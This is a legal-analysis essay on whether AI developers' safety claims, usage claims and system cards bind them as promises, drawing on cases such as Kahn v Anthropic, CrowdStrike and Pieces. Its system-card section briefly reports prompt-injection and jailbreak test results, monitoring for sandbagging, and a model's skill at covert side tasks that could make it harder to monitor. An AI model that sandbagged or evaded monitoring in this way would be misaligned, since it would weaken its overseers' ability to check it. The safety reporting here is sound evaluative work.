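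A buyer's expertise can also give a vague phrase a more definite meaning. A consumer would probably take "enterprise-grade" as sales talk. A bank's security team might reasonably take it to mean audit logs, access controls and encryption, because products sold under that label usually have them. The bank could argue that the phrase had a factual meaning in its trade, but it would need evidence of that usage. Without it, the developer would answer that an expert buyer knows especially well how loosely sellers use the phrase.

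Courts have started to consider technical language in suits by shareholders who say a company misled them about its AI. One such suit concerned Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors. According to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), a federal court in Michigan let investors pursue a claim over the statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because staff intervened remotely. It dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous". The companies had consistently explained that "fully driverless" meant only that no safety driver sat in the car, and they had disclosed the remote operators.

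The law firm Cooley (2026) explains what seems to be the same ruling differently. It thinks technical terms survived because judges feel less able to assess them at an early stage, while plain-English versions of the same claim failed. Both explanations may be partly right, but Law360's is more useful to a developer, which can publish definitions of its terms but cannot control how confident a judge feels.

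A vague claim also gains content from the specific details around it. "Industry-leading resistance to hidden instructions" is puffery by itself. If the developer adds "0.5% of attacks succeeded in our tests", "industry-leading" still promises little, but the customer can compare the figure with the test records. A named standard also gives the customer something to check. In January 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and said this validated its "disciplined, externally audited approach" to responsible AI. "Disciplined" is too vague to litigate, but it is easy to establish whether an outside body certified the company, and for which products.

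Two cases about children's car seats, decided under New York consumer law within months of each other, show how fine the distinctions can be. In the first, a company that had advertised a "higher standard of safety" and German engineering recalled a seat because a pin in the harness tended to break. *“higher standard of safety” is puffery even as to child car seats* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim as too vague. The judge saw a "meaningful difference" between claiming to offer the safest product and claiming to set the highest standards, because standards in the abstract are aspirations. *safety claims aren’t vague in context of child car seats* (Tushnet, 2026) describes the second case, in which the court ruled against the manufacturer Nuna. The court treated "premium", "timeless" and "expertly engineered" as opinion, but found that statements about rigorous testing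 and compliance with safety standards were plausibly more than puffery.

Anthropic's statement that it extensively tests its models to meet its own safety standards falls between these two cases. The part about testing resembles Nuna's claim, while the standards resemble the first company's, and a buyer who relied on them would first have to find out what they were.

### Crashes, autonomy and "state-of-the-art"

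The fullest recent discussion of software safety claims is in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed a reported 8.5 million Windows computers. Investors sued over fifteen statements. The court found that they had plausibly shown only two to be false or misleading, and its treatment of the others varied:

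- "Doesn't blue screen endpoints with failed updates", meaning that failed updates do not crash customers' computers, was "arguably immaterial puffery". The court also called it "corporate cheerleading".
- "We test more than anyone else" could not support a claim, because investors had taken it out of context. The chief executive was talking about outside tests of how well the software stopped intruders.
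- A claim that the company's updates "enhance" its existing products was too general and positive to support a claim.
- "Our technical staff monitors and tests our software on a regular basis" had not been shown to be false. Investors knew that the kind of update that failed went out to every customer automatically.
- "Meets" the requirements of two federal security programmes was plausibly false or misleading, because the investors alleged that CrowdStrike had no separate quality assurance team and that the rules required one. The judge called part of this question close.

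The suit failed anyway because investors have to show that a company intended to deceive them or was severely reckless, and the court found too little sign of either. A customer suing on a promise would not have to prove intent. Two weeks after the ruling, the lead investor told the court that it would not amend its complaint, according to Bernstein Litowitz's *Lead Plaintiff’s Notice of Intention Not to Amend Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026).

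The ruling on blue screens is hard to reconcile with *Royal*. "Doesn't blue screen endpoints" and "could not cause fires" both deny that a product will cause a specific, visible failure. The audience explains part of the difference. CrowdStrike's president was speaking at an investor briefing, and the company's annual reports warned of errors and outages, so the court thought no reasonable investor would rely on the remark. The rest of the sentence, about how often such crashes happen "across the industry", also made it sound like a boast about rivals. A sales engineer who gave the same answer to a hospital that had asked about crashes would be much closer to Royal's service department. The court also qualified its view with "arguably" and had the warnings as a second reason, so a developer should be cautious about relying on the case in a dispute with a customer.

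Chancellor McCormick's fraud ruling in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (2026) is stronger authority against sellers of AI, because it went beyond the pleading stage. Two founders had sent an investor a presentation about a physiotherapy app. It described a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and an app that "is visually monitoring the user". There was no working product, and one founder admitted that the platform was only a "vision". The investor had lent $250,000.

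The founders argued that the investor was complaining about forward-looking statements. McCormick answered that the slides used the present tense and had no caveats. Her analysis of the fraud claim does not mention puffery, but Bloomberg Government read the decision as limiting the puffery defence. That reading is fair, but the case was easy because the product did not exist, so the decision gives little guidance on a model that works most of the time.

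In most of the other AI cases brought by investors, the main issue has been whether the statement was false, and puffery has been secondary. Law360 reviewed nine rulings in cases filed between 2023 and mid-2025 and found that courts had dismissed at least part of every case. The challenge to Cruise's statement that its cars were "safer than a human driver" failed because the investors had described erratic driving without comparing it to how people drive. But a New York court let a claim proceed over a logistics company's "complex AI software" because former staff said the work involved manual computations and 100 IT employees.

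In an investor suit, the data company Innodata argued that calling its platform "state-of-the-art" was puffery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*. The judge dismissed the suit in April 2026 for a different reason. The investor's witnesses had admitted that the company had at least one functional AI product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026).

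Statements about future plans are not automatically puffery either. In *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*, Weinstein, Richter and Epstein describe a Delaware magistrate's refusal in March 2026 to dismiss a fraud claim over the sale of a software company, based on the buyer's alleged statements about its plans after the sale. An account manager's specific spoken statement about what the developer will do next year may therefore carry more weight than a polished but vague sentence on its website.

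### A dozen phrases

The labels are predictions, because no court has ruled on most of the phrases below as used by an AI developer. Each label applies to a phrase that a business customer reads standing alone on a product page.

| Phrase | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Industry-leading safety" | Puffery | It names no rival, test or measure. |
| "Responsible by design" | Puffery | Nobody could check it, and a reasonable buyer would hear an attitude. |
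| "Built to the highest safety standards" | Puffery | The first car-seat ruling treated such standards as aspirations. A named standard would change the answer. |
| "State-of-the-art safeguards" | Probably puffery | The phrase is general praise, though it might imply that the developer has some working safeguards. |
| "Enterprise-grade" | Puffery, with exceptions | A buyer might prove that its trade gives the phrase a settled meaning. |
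| "Very low error rate" | Opinion or puffery | Royal's "very low" frequency of repairs failed for lack of detail. |
| "Errors in fewer than 2% of answers" | Fact, possibly a warranty | It has a number, like Royal's service calls. The developer will argue about which questions count. |
| "Our safest model yet" | Fact, but a thin one | The comparison is with the developer's own earlier models, and it holds the results. The claim is false if those results show the opposite, but the model may still be unsafe. |
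| "Safer than a human agent" | Fact that is hard to disprove | As in the Cruise case, the customer needs evidence about people as well as the model. |
| "Extensively tested and ready for production" | Fact, possibly a warranty | This is almost Royal's claim about its copiers. |
| "Tested by external experts" | Fact | It is false if nobody outside the company tested the model. It implies little about what they found. |
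| "We never train on your data" | Probably a promise | It is definite, and it concerns conduct that the developer controls. |

"Our safest model yet" is the hardest phrase to classify. The car-seat judge treated a claim to offer the safest product as more concrete than a claim about standards, which favours the customer. But "safest" combines many things. If a new model refused more dangerous requests than the old one but also deleted more files without permission, the developer could defend the phrase by choosing refusals as the measure. A deployer who had asked specifically about deleted files would have a better claim, because it would be clear from the question which measure counted.

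### Whether the defence rewards vagueness

Suppose two developers sell similar models. One publishes the success rate of attacks on its model, and the other calls its model's defences "unmatched". If both models fail, only the first developer has given its customers a figure to sue on, so the rule seems to penalise the more informative developer. Cooley warns that technical AI terms increase the risk of litigation, and a cautious marketing department might respond by writing less precisely. Tushnet, a law professor, responded sarcastically to the car-seat judge's distinction between a safe product and safe standards, saying that requiring consumers "to read like lawyers always goes well". Parents who saw that advertisement probably did not notice the difference, and the company presumably chose the word "safety" because parents care about it.

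The usual reply is that the law does not hold sellers liable for words that nobody takes literally. Sellers constantly praise what they sell, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning puts it, and the law does not require them to make good on every claim. If "great machines" were a warranty, any disappointed buyer could go to trial over whether the machines were great. Sellers would then qualify every sentence, and buyers would learn no more than they do now.

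The puffery defence works well for praise that buyers can judge for themselves. A restaurant that calls its soup the best in town misleads nobody, because customers can taste it. But a deployer can try a model for a month without finding out how it behaves under a rare attack, so it has more reason to rely on the developer's general safety assurances, and the developer knows this. Under the test in *Royal*, it matters whether the buyer could be expected to exercise its own judgement, which is a good argument for reading safety claims a little more strictly than praise for a model's prose style. A judge would still need some definite content to enforce.

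The unfairness is also smaller when the customer can ask questions. A large deployer that reads "unmatched" can send the developer a questionnaire, and a developer that refuses to give figures may lose the sale to a competitor that publishes them. Small firms that buy online with a credit card have nobody to ask, and they are the most likely to choose a model because of a phrase like "industry-leading safety", which gives them almost nothing to enforce.

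## What happened when AI companies' claims were challenged

In 2026 some of Anthropic's customers sued over a specific statement to buyers, that its Claude Max subscriptions gave "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. The case, Kahn v Anthropic, is probably the closest recent one to a claim that an AI developer broke a promise on its own website, although it concerns how much customers could use the model and not how safely it behaved.

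### Five or twenty times more usage

Anthropic's Pro plan cost $17 to $20 a month, and its two Max plans cost $100 and $200. Kahn (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, describes moving from Pro to the $100 plan in January 2026 and to the $200 plan in April, mainly to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The $200 plan allowed twenty times more usage than Pro in each five-hour session. But Anthropic also set weekly limits, which were not twenty times higher than Pro's. Kahn found that one session at full use could consume 15% of his weekly allowance, so about seven would exhaust it.

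Kahn's best evidence came from Anthropic. When it announced the weekly limits in July 2025, it emailed the subscribers to each plan separately and told them roughly how many hours they could expect with Sonnet 4, one of its models at the time. A subscriber saw only the figures for their own plan and could not compare them with the others. Kahn put the three emails together:

| Plan | Hours a week, from Anthropic's emails | Hours a week if the advertised multiple applied weekly | Actual multiple of Pro |
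|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6 |

On these figures, an hour on the $200 plan cost slightly more than an hour on the $100 plan, although the sales page advertised a 50% saving. The multiples are approximate because Anthropic gave ranges for "most" users, and they apply to only one model.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that the plan terms clearly referred to extra usage per session, as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Its other defence was that it had not promised fixed usage rates, according to the Law360 headline *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

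Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the case continue in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, dated 6 November 2026. He reasoned that customers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect five or twenty times more usage per month. An asterisk on the sales page led to a note that usage limits applied, but the explanation that the multiples applied per session was further away. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users*, quotes the judge as placing it "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". She also reports what happened to each claim:

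- The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation went ahead.
- Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, the claim of a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, went ahead. The judge dismissed Kahn's, with permission to try again, because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal and not commercial purposes.
- The judge dismissed the claims under two other California laws, on unfair business practices and false advertising.
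- He also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend their complaint. If they did not, Anthropic has until 16 December to respond to the current one. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Judge Tse has not found that Anthropic misled anyone or broke a contract.

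### The number at the checkout

In his original contract claim, Kahn alleged that he had a contract for a monthly subscription, that he had paid for it, and that Anthropic broke it by failing to supply five or twenty times Pro's usage "as advertised". He did not allege a collateral contract, and did not need to, because he bought directly from Anthropic and could treat the advertised number as a term of the subscription. He and Smith have since filed a joint complaint. If that complaint makes the claim in the same way, then Tse accepted that a number on a sales page was at least arguably part of the contract.

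That would help a deployer that buys directly from a developer, but the number in Kahn was unusually prominent. It appeared on the screen where customers chose a plan and again where they entered their card details, and it was the main difference between a $20 plan and a $200 one. Buyers read "20x more usage" as a statement of quantity, like the weight on a bag of flour, rather than an opinion. Safety claims rarely define a product in that way, though one would if a developer sold a premium plan as making half as many unauthorised changes to files as the basic plan.

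Kahn also argued that customers could subscribe without seeing the pages that explained the limits, because those pages were not part of the sign-up process. A developer could turn that argument against a deployer. If a qualification two links from the sales page is too remote to protect the developer, a reassuring sentence two links away may be too remote to form part of the bargain, unless the deployer can show that someone read it before signing. Tse was also considering how reasonable consumers would read the page, whereas a court would expect a bank's procurement team to follow the links.

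The two claims that survived for both plaintiffs are the ones a business could bring. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act protects people who buy for personal, family or household use, so a deployer could not rely on it. Anthropic also argued that its subscriptions were neither "goods" nor "services" under that Act, and Tse rejected this. His view does not settle whether a model supplied over the internet counts as goods under the Uniform Commercial Code, because the Code has its own definition and Kahn mainly argued that he had bought a service.

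The dates in the case show why it can matter whether a statement was a promise. Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025 and announced weekly limits more than three months later. Kahn bought after the change, but the class he wants to represent includes everyone who subscribed from April. For the earliest buyers, "5x more usage" may have been true when they read it. A true statement of fact does not become a misrepresentation because the seller later changes the product. A promise to supply five times the usage, however, would cover every month they had paid for. Anthropic would answer that each monthly renewal was a new purchase, and that it had warned on its page that plans could change at its discretion. A deployer on a three-year contract would have a much stronger argument than a monthly subscriber that the promise was meant to last.

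Anthropic has since specified the period its capacity figures cover, so a customer suing over them would no longer have to argue about it. In November 2026 it replaced the $200 plan with one called Ultra. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic advertises Ultra as giving ten times Pro's weekly capacity. The $100 plan now offers five times Pro's capacity both per session and per week.

### Error rates quoted to hospitals

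Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts and summarises clinical notes for hospitals, published figures about safety, whereas Anthropic's figure was about quantity. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that Pieces' website put the rate of "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading outputs) below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

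Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated Pieces under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state called the rates "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have broken the Act. In late August 2024, the two sides asked a Texas court to approve a settlement (Holland & Knight, 2024). Pieces agreed to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have a third party substantiate them, and in return the state released its claims over the figures. Pieces said that this was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive.

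Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement would last five years, and that the state could end it after one year on request. No judge has decided whether the rate was wrong, so the episode shows only that a state doubted the figures enough to act.

The settlement also does not establish whether Pieces had promised the rate to anyone. Pieces made its promises in the settlement to the State of Texas. The hospitals were not parties, so a hospital that wanted compensation would have needed its own claim.

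If a hospital had asked Pieces about errors, been given the figure of one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, and signed because of it, several facts would suggest that the figure was a promise. It was precise, Pieces had developed the metric and held the data, and hospitals care about false entries in patients' records. A court might still read the statement only as a report of Pieces' own tests, like OpenAI's result from its Codex tasks.

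Even with a promise about future performance, the hospital would find it hard to prove a breach. If it generated 50,000 summaries a year and the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, it would expect one severe error every two years. By chance, it would still see two or more in about 9% of years, and three or more in about 1.4%. Two errors in a year would therefore be weak evidence of a breach, and the hospital would need either several more or the test records. It would also have to settle what counts as "severe". The Texas settlement addressed this problem by requiring Pieces to define its terms, because an undefined rate is difficult to enforce.

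Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* stresses that Pieces sold to businesses. Consumer protection law may therefore also apply to what a developer tells its business customers.

### Scanners sold to schools

The US Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in November 2024 against Evolv Technologies, which sold security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. Evolv promoted the scanners as using AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as keys and laptops. The Commission alleged, under the federal ban on deceptive business practices, that Evolv had made false claims about how accurately the scanners detected weapons, how they compared with metal detectors, and how much labour they saved.

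According to the complaint, a student got a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv's two main selling points conflicted, because a scanner can catch more weapons if it stops more people with laptops. A claim about detection therefore means little unless the seller gives the false alarm rate at the same setting. The same applies to AI safeguards, because a filter that blocks nearly every dangerous request may also refuse many legitimate ones.

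Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about its products and to let certain schools cancel multi-year contracts. Contract law sometimes gives similar relief to a buyer who signed because of a false statement. But the schools got this relief because a regulator negotiated it, and they did not have to show that Evolv had promised them anything. The settlement did not compensate them for disruption or for the student's injury.

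A school seeking damages for a broken promise would have needed to look at what Evolv's sales staff had told it. A statement such as "It will detect knives of this size at the setting we recommend" would have been a strong basis for a claim. Evolv would probably have argued that the school chose the setting, just as a deployer chooses how to configure a model.

### An investor and a trading system

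Tyndaris v VWM concerned an account that Tyndaris, an investment firm, managed for VWM, the company of Hong Kong investor Samathur Li. The account traded on signals from K1, a computer system that was supposed to read news and social media and predict the mood of the market. K1 began trading in late 2017, and VWM stopped the trading after the account lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued in the English Commercial Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do and how thoroughly it had been tested. Tyndaris denied this.

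No published judgment decides those allegations, and the parties appear to have settled before trial. Most of the dispute was about what a salesman said, although commentators have often presented the case as an early test of who pays when an AI system loses money. VWM's complaint would have raised the same legal questions if a human trader had supplied the signals.

VWM relied on misrepresentation and not on a collateral promise. That made sense because Tyndaris was already its contracting partner, so VWM did not need a second contract to sue it. A claim that K1 analysed news in real time was a statement of fact that Tyndaris could have promised was true. Simulated past returns were facts about a simulation, and any suggestion that K1 would repeat them was a forecast. Under *Esso v Mardon*, VWM could probably have argued at most that Tyndaris had promised to prepare the forecast with care.

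Another company had built K1, which complicates that argument. If Tyndaris had only passed on the builder's description, it would have resembled the car owner in *Oscar Chess*, who repeated the date in the registration book. But Tyndaris presented itself as a professional money manager, so a client could reasonably expect it to have checked the description. Many firms that sell products built on another company's model are in the same position as Tyndaris when a customer asks about the model's safety.

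### The states' suits against OpenAI

The largest disputes over safety claims in 2026 concern what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued the company in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their central allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

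The suits are at an early stage and rest on laws against deceiving the public. A state suing on behalf of its residents did not sign up for ChatGPT in reliance on anything OpenAI wrote, so it has no collateral contract to enforce.

If the states won, a court might find that OpenAI knew of particular dangers when it called the product safe, and internal documents that would help deployers and others sue could become public. But the findings would concern ChatGPT, with OpenAI's own settings and filters. A hospital that built an assistant on one of OpenAI's models through a cloud platform would still have to connect those findings to the model it bought and show what OpenAI had told it.

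### Misled, or promised

Deception law and contract law both start from how a reasonable audience would understand the words. In Kahn, the judge's view that customers could take "20x more usage" to mean usage per month is therefore relevant to both kinds of claim. But a deception claim can succeed even if the seller promised nothing, because the statement only has to be likely to mislead.

In *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026), Bracewell and Syed explain that, on the attorney general's reading of the Texas Act, a company can violate it through deceptive statements that no consumer relied on, even old or obscure ones. In suing the games company Roblox, the state cited a 2009 blog post and a 2013 magazine interview. By contrast, a deployer that claimed a 2009 blog post was a collateral contract would lose unless it could show that it had read the post and signed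 because of it.

The two kinds of law can also treat an ambiguous sentence differently. Under the test that Tse applied, Kahn and Smith need only show that a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled, not that theirs is the only sensible reading. For the contract claim, a court must eventually decide what Anthropic promised. If the promise was for twenty times more usage per session, Anthropic kept it, even if thousands of customers misunderstood, but if it was per month, Anthropic broke it. California law helps the customer here, because a court that cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity will read the words against the party that wrote them.

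A developer can also break a promise without deceiving anyone. If it honestly tells a deployer that a model will stay available until the end of 2028 but withdraws it early to save money, a regulator would struggle to call the statement deceptive. The deployer could still sue if the statement was a promise.

A regulator's success may make a later contract claim harder. After Texas announced its doubts about Pieces' error rates in September 2024, a hospital that renewed its contract in 2025 could not easily claim to have relied on those rates. It would have been better off asking Pieces for a new figure, with a definition of "severe", before renewing.

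## How model documentation would be read

Most deployers never ask a supplier for an error rate, as a hospital might, and choose a model partly on documentation that the developer wrote for everyone. A court would apply the same tests to that documentation as to a sales email. But one system card can contain hundreds of statements, and the court would have to assess each one separately, as the judges in *Royal Business Machines* did with the claims about copiers.

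Three cards from September 2026 show the range of model documentation: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All three companies have since released newer models, though OpenAI kept most of the same headings in its November card for GPT-6.2. Nearly every statement in these cards that would interest a deployer's lawyer falls into one of six categories: the result of a past test, a finding that a particular danger was not found, a decision about a risk level, a description of a safeguard, a limitation or piece of advice, or an undertaking about what the developer will do.

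### Results of past tests

OpenAI tested how well Astra resists prompt injection, the kind of attack that worried the freight company. In its own automated test, Astra had a success rate of 99.79%, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Both figures can be true because the attacks differed and Gray Swan gave the attacker more tries. If the freight company read only the first figure, it would have a very optimistic view of its risk.

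Google DeepMind gives its safety scores only as changes from the previous model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash on a multilingual safety test, and Google describes the result as having "regressed slightly". Without the earlier model's score, a deployer cannot tell how often either model fails.

Like the result from the Codex tasks, these figures are reports of past tests, so a deployer could complain only if the developer had misreported them. An English court would probably treat them as statements of fact, though an American court applying section 2-313 could treat them as express warranties.

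Developers can misreport results by mistake. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Suppose a clinic had signed a contract on 10 September because of the original scores. If OpenAI had promised that the scores were accurate, it would be in breach even if the mistake was understandable. If it had only represented them as accurate, the clinic's right to damages might depend on whether OpenAI had been careless. If the correction was small, the clinic would probably have little loss to claim.

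### Ten harmful outputs in ten thousand

Suppose a developer writes in a model card that its model gave harmful outputs to 10 of 10,000 test prompts. That is a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. An online pharmacy builds a customer assistant on the model. Its pharmacists review the first 20,000 replies and find 80 harmful ones, or 0.4%.

The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the developer's result reasonably well. The developer gives a range because another 10,000 prompts of the same kind might, by chance, have produced 6 harmful outputs or 15. Even at the highest rate in that range, the pharmacy could expect about 36 harmful replies, but it saw 80.

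The pharmacy's count is also subject to luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between its results and the test's. The test supplied a third of the 30,000 outputs, so if both had the same underlying rate, it should have produced about 30 of the 90 harmful ones. It produced 10, and the chance of it producing 10 or fewer is roughly one in a million. This assumes that the replies are independent, so the evidence would be weaker if one customer had caused 50 of the pharmacy's 80 harmful outputs by repeating a question.

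A different mix of prompts could explain the whole gap. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 test prompts (2.5%) were about doses and drug interactions, and 5 of those drew harmful outputs (2%). The other 9,750 prompts also drew 5 (about 0.05%). Questions about medicines make up 18% of the pharmacy's traffic. If the model behaved exactly as it did in the test, 3,600 medicine questions would produce 72 harmful replies and the other 16,400 questions would produce about 8, for a total of 80.

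The way a deployer sets up the model can matter even more. Anthropic put the same harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in two configurations. Through the API, the programming interface that most deployers use, and without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of its responses were harmless. On Anthropic's claude.ai service, which adds such instructions, 99.53% were harmless. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high in the first configuration. Anthropic's strict grading also affects the results. Its graders flagged some replies that discouraged drug use because they also contained practical detail.

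A court could read the developer's sentence about the 10,000 prompts in three ways:

| Reading | What the developer answers for | What would break the promise | What the 0.4% shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true report | It ran this test and counted 10 harmful outputs | The records show a different count, or staff left out bad results | Nothing on its own |
| A rate in use | Customers will see about 0.1% | A clearly higher rate in service | A breach, if the pharmacy counts harm as the developer did |
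| Reasonable care | It designed, ran and described the test competently | A careful developer would have tested differently or explained the limits | A reason to ask for the test records |

The first reading is the most likely for a public model card. The second reading is hard to support because a reasonable pharmacy knows that the developer can't foresee what its customers will ask. It would be easier to support if the pharmacy had sent the developer 500 real customer questions and asked what rate to expect, and the developer had answered 0.1%.

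The third reading applies the promise that the court found in *Esso v Mardon*. This reading is easier to support than the second, but a judge may hesitate to find such a promise in a document written for no particular reader. The pharmacy would also need more evidence than the gap, because the mix of prompts explains it. The pharmacy would have a better case if the developer had called its prompts representative of healthcare use when only 250 of them were about medicines.

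If the card had included the breakdown, the pharmacy could have predicted the problem before it signed. With five failures in 250 prompts, the failure rate for medicine questions could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.6%, so the pharmacy should have expected a rate between 0.2% and 0.9% on its own traffic. A deployer that asks for results by type of prompt and weights them by its own traffic gets a much more useful figure than the headline one.

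### Findings that nothing turned up

Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1. OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Google's specialist testers "found no egregious concerns" outside the areas its policies cover.

A reasonable deployer would take any of these to mean that competent people had looked in a way that might have found the problem, not that the danger does not exist. Such a statement would therefore be false if staff had found a critical jailbreak and left it out, and misleading if hardly anyone had looked. A court would probably treat it as a statement of fact about the search, like the description of the hotel's tenant as "most desirable", which implied that the sellers knew nothing against him.

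Anthropic describes its search in enough detail for a reader to judge it. The testing company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts on cyberattacks and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures in *n* random trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, or roughly 1 in 2,200 here. Real attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the true risk could be higher. In another exercise, testers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and got a working exploit in four of ten sessions, each time with help from a weaker model. Whether that counts against "critical severity" depends on Anthropic's definition of the term.

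Other parts of a card can also weaken a reassuring finding. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. But Anthropic also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A deployer that quoted only the first finding would be relying on only part of what Anthropic told it.

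### Risk levels and safeguards

Developers also decide which level of danger a model has reached under their own frameworks. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating and is also "High" for AI self-improvement, while the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol falls below "High" for self-improvement. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one, and adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty".

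These are expert opinions, and a court would probably ask only whether the developer held them and had carried out the assessment they imply. Google DeepMind implies a less extensive assessment than most developers do because it explains its reasoning. It found no meaningful new capabilities in Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 Flash, so it is "confident" that the newer model is "unlikely" to reach any of its danger levels. A reader who knows this cannot complain that Google did not repeat every test.

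Few deployers would have a reason to sue over a model's risk level. The levels concern weapons, major cyberattacks and the automation of research, so a low rating would not support a claim by a retailer whose assistant invents discounts. A bank whose security policy bars models above a certain level might be an exception, but it would need the developer to confirm the level in answer to a question, because a public rating can change when the developer learns more.

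Descriptions of safeguards matter more to deployers, since they concern what the developer does with the customer's traffic. OpenAI says it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment of Astra, meaning every use in which the model operates other software. The statement is specific, and OpenAI controls the monitoring. A deployer would reasonably expect the monitoring to cover its own use and to continue for some time. A court would readily treat the sentence as a statement of fact at launch, but it might want clearer words before finding a promise to keep the monitoring running. It is unclear whether "our external deployment" includes customers who reach the model through another company's cloud, so those customers should ask.

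Other statements about safeguards are less definite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement. Anthropic says its safeguards for Fable 5.1 "are designed to block" certain dangerous exchanges, which describes an aim. It also says that its filters will still block some harmless requests, so a security firm whose legitimate work was blocked could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised otherwise.

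### Warnings next to firmer sentences

A court would read a firm statement together with the warnings around it, but not all warnings have the same effect. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its tests of difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic". This warning is specific and appears in the same section as the results, so no reasonable deployer could treat those rates as a forecast of its own error rates.

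Some caveats reassure the reader. OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and it expects the resulting error rates "to be much higher than the true error rates in production". If the pharmacy's developer had put a similar caveat beside its 0.1% figure, the pharmacy would have had reason to expect fewer harmful replies than the test showed. It could then have asked what the developer based that expectation on, as Mardon did with Esso's forecast.

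General warnings protect a developer less than specific ones. Google notes that Gemini 3.8 Flash may show general limitations of foundation models "such as hallucinations". Any buyer already knows that, so the note would not excuse a wrong figure elsewhere in the card. Such warnings are common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had some kind of card, but only 376 had any safety-specific content. The safety sections often consisted of broad disclaimers, without describing the tests behind them or the failures testers saw.

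Chae and colleagues argue that model cards can pass on information but cannot divide responsibility between a developer and those who build on its model. That fits most of the cards they studied, which make no definite claims that a court could enforce. But the argument is too broad as a statement of contract law. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co, the Court of Appeal held the company to the £100 promised in its advertisement, even though the advertisement was not designed to allocate responsibility.

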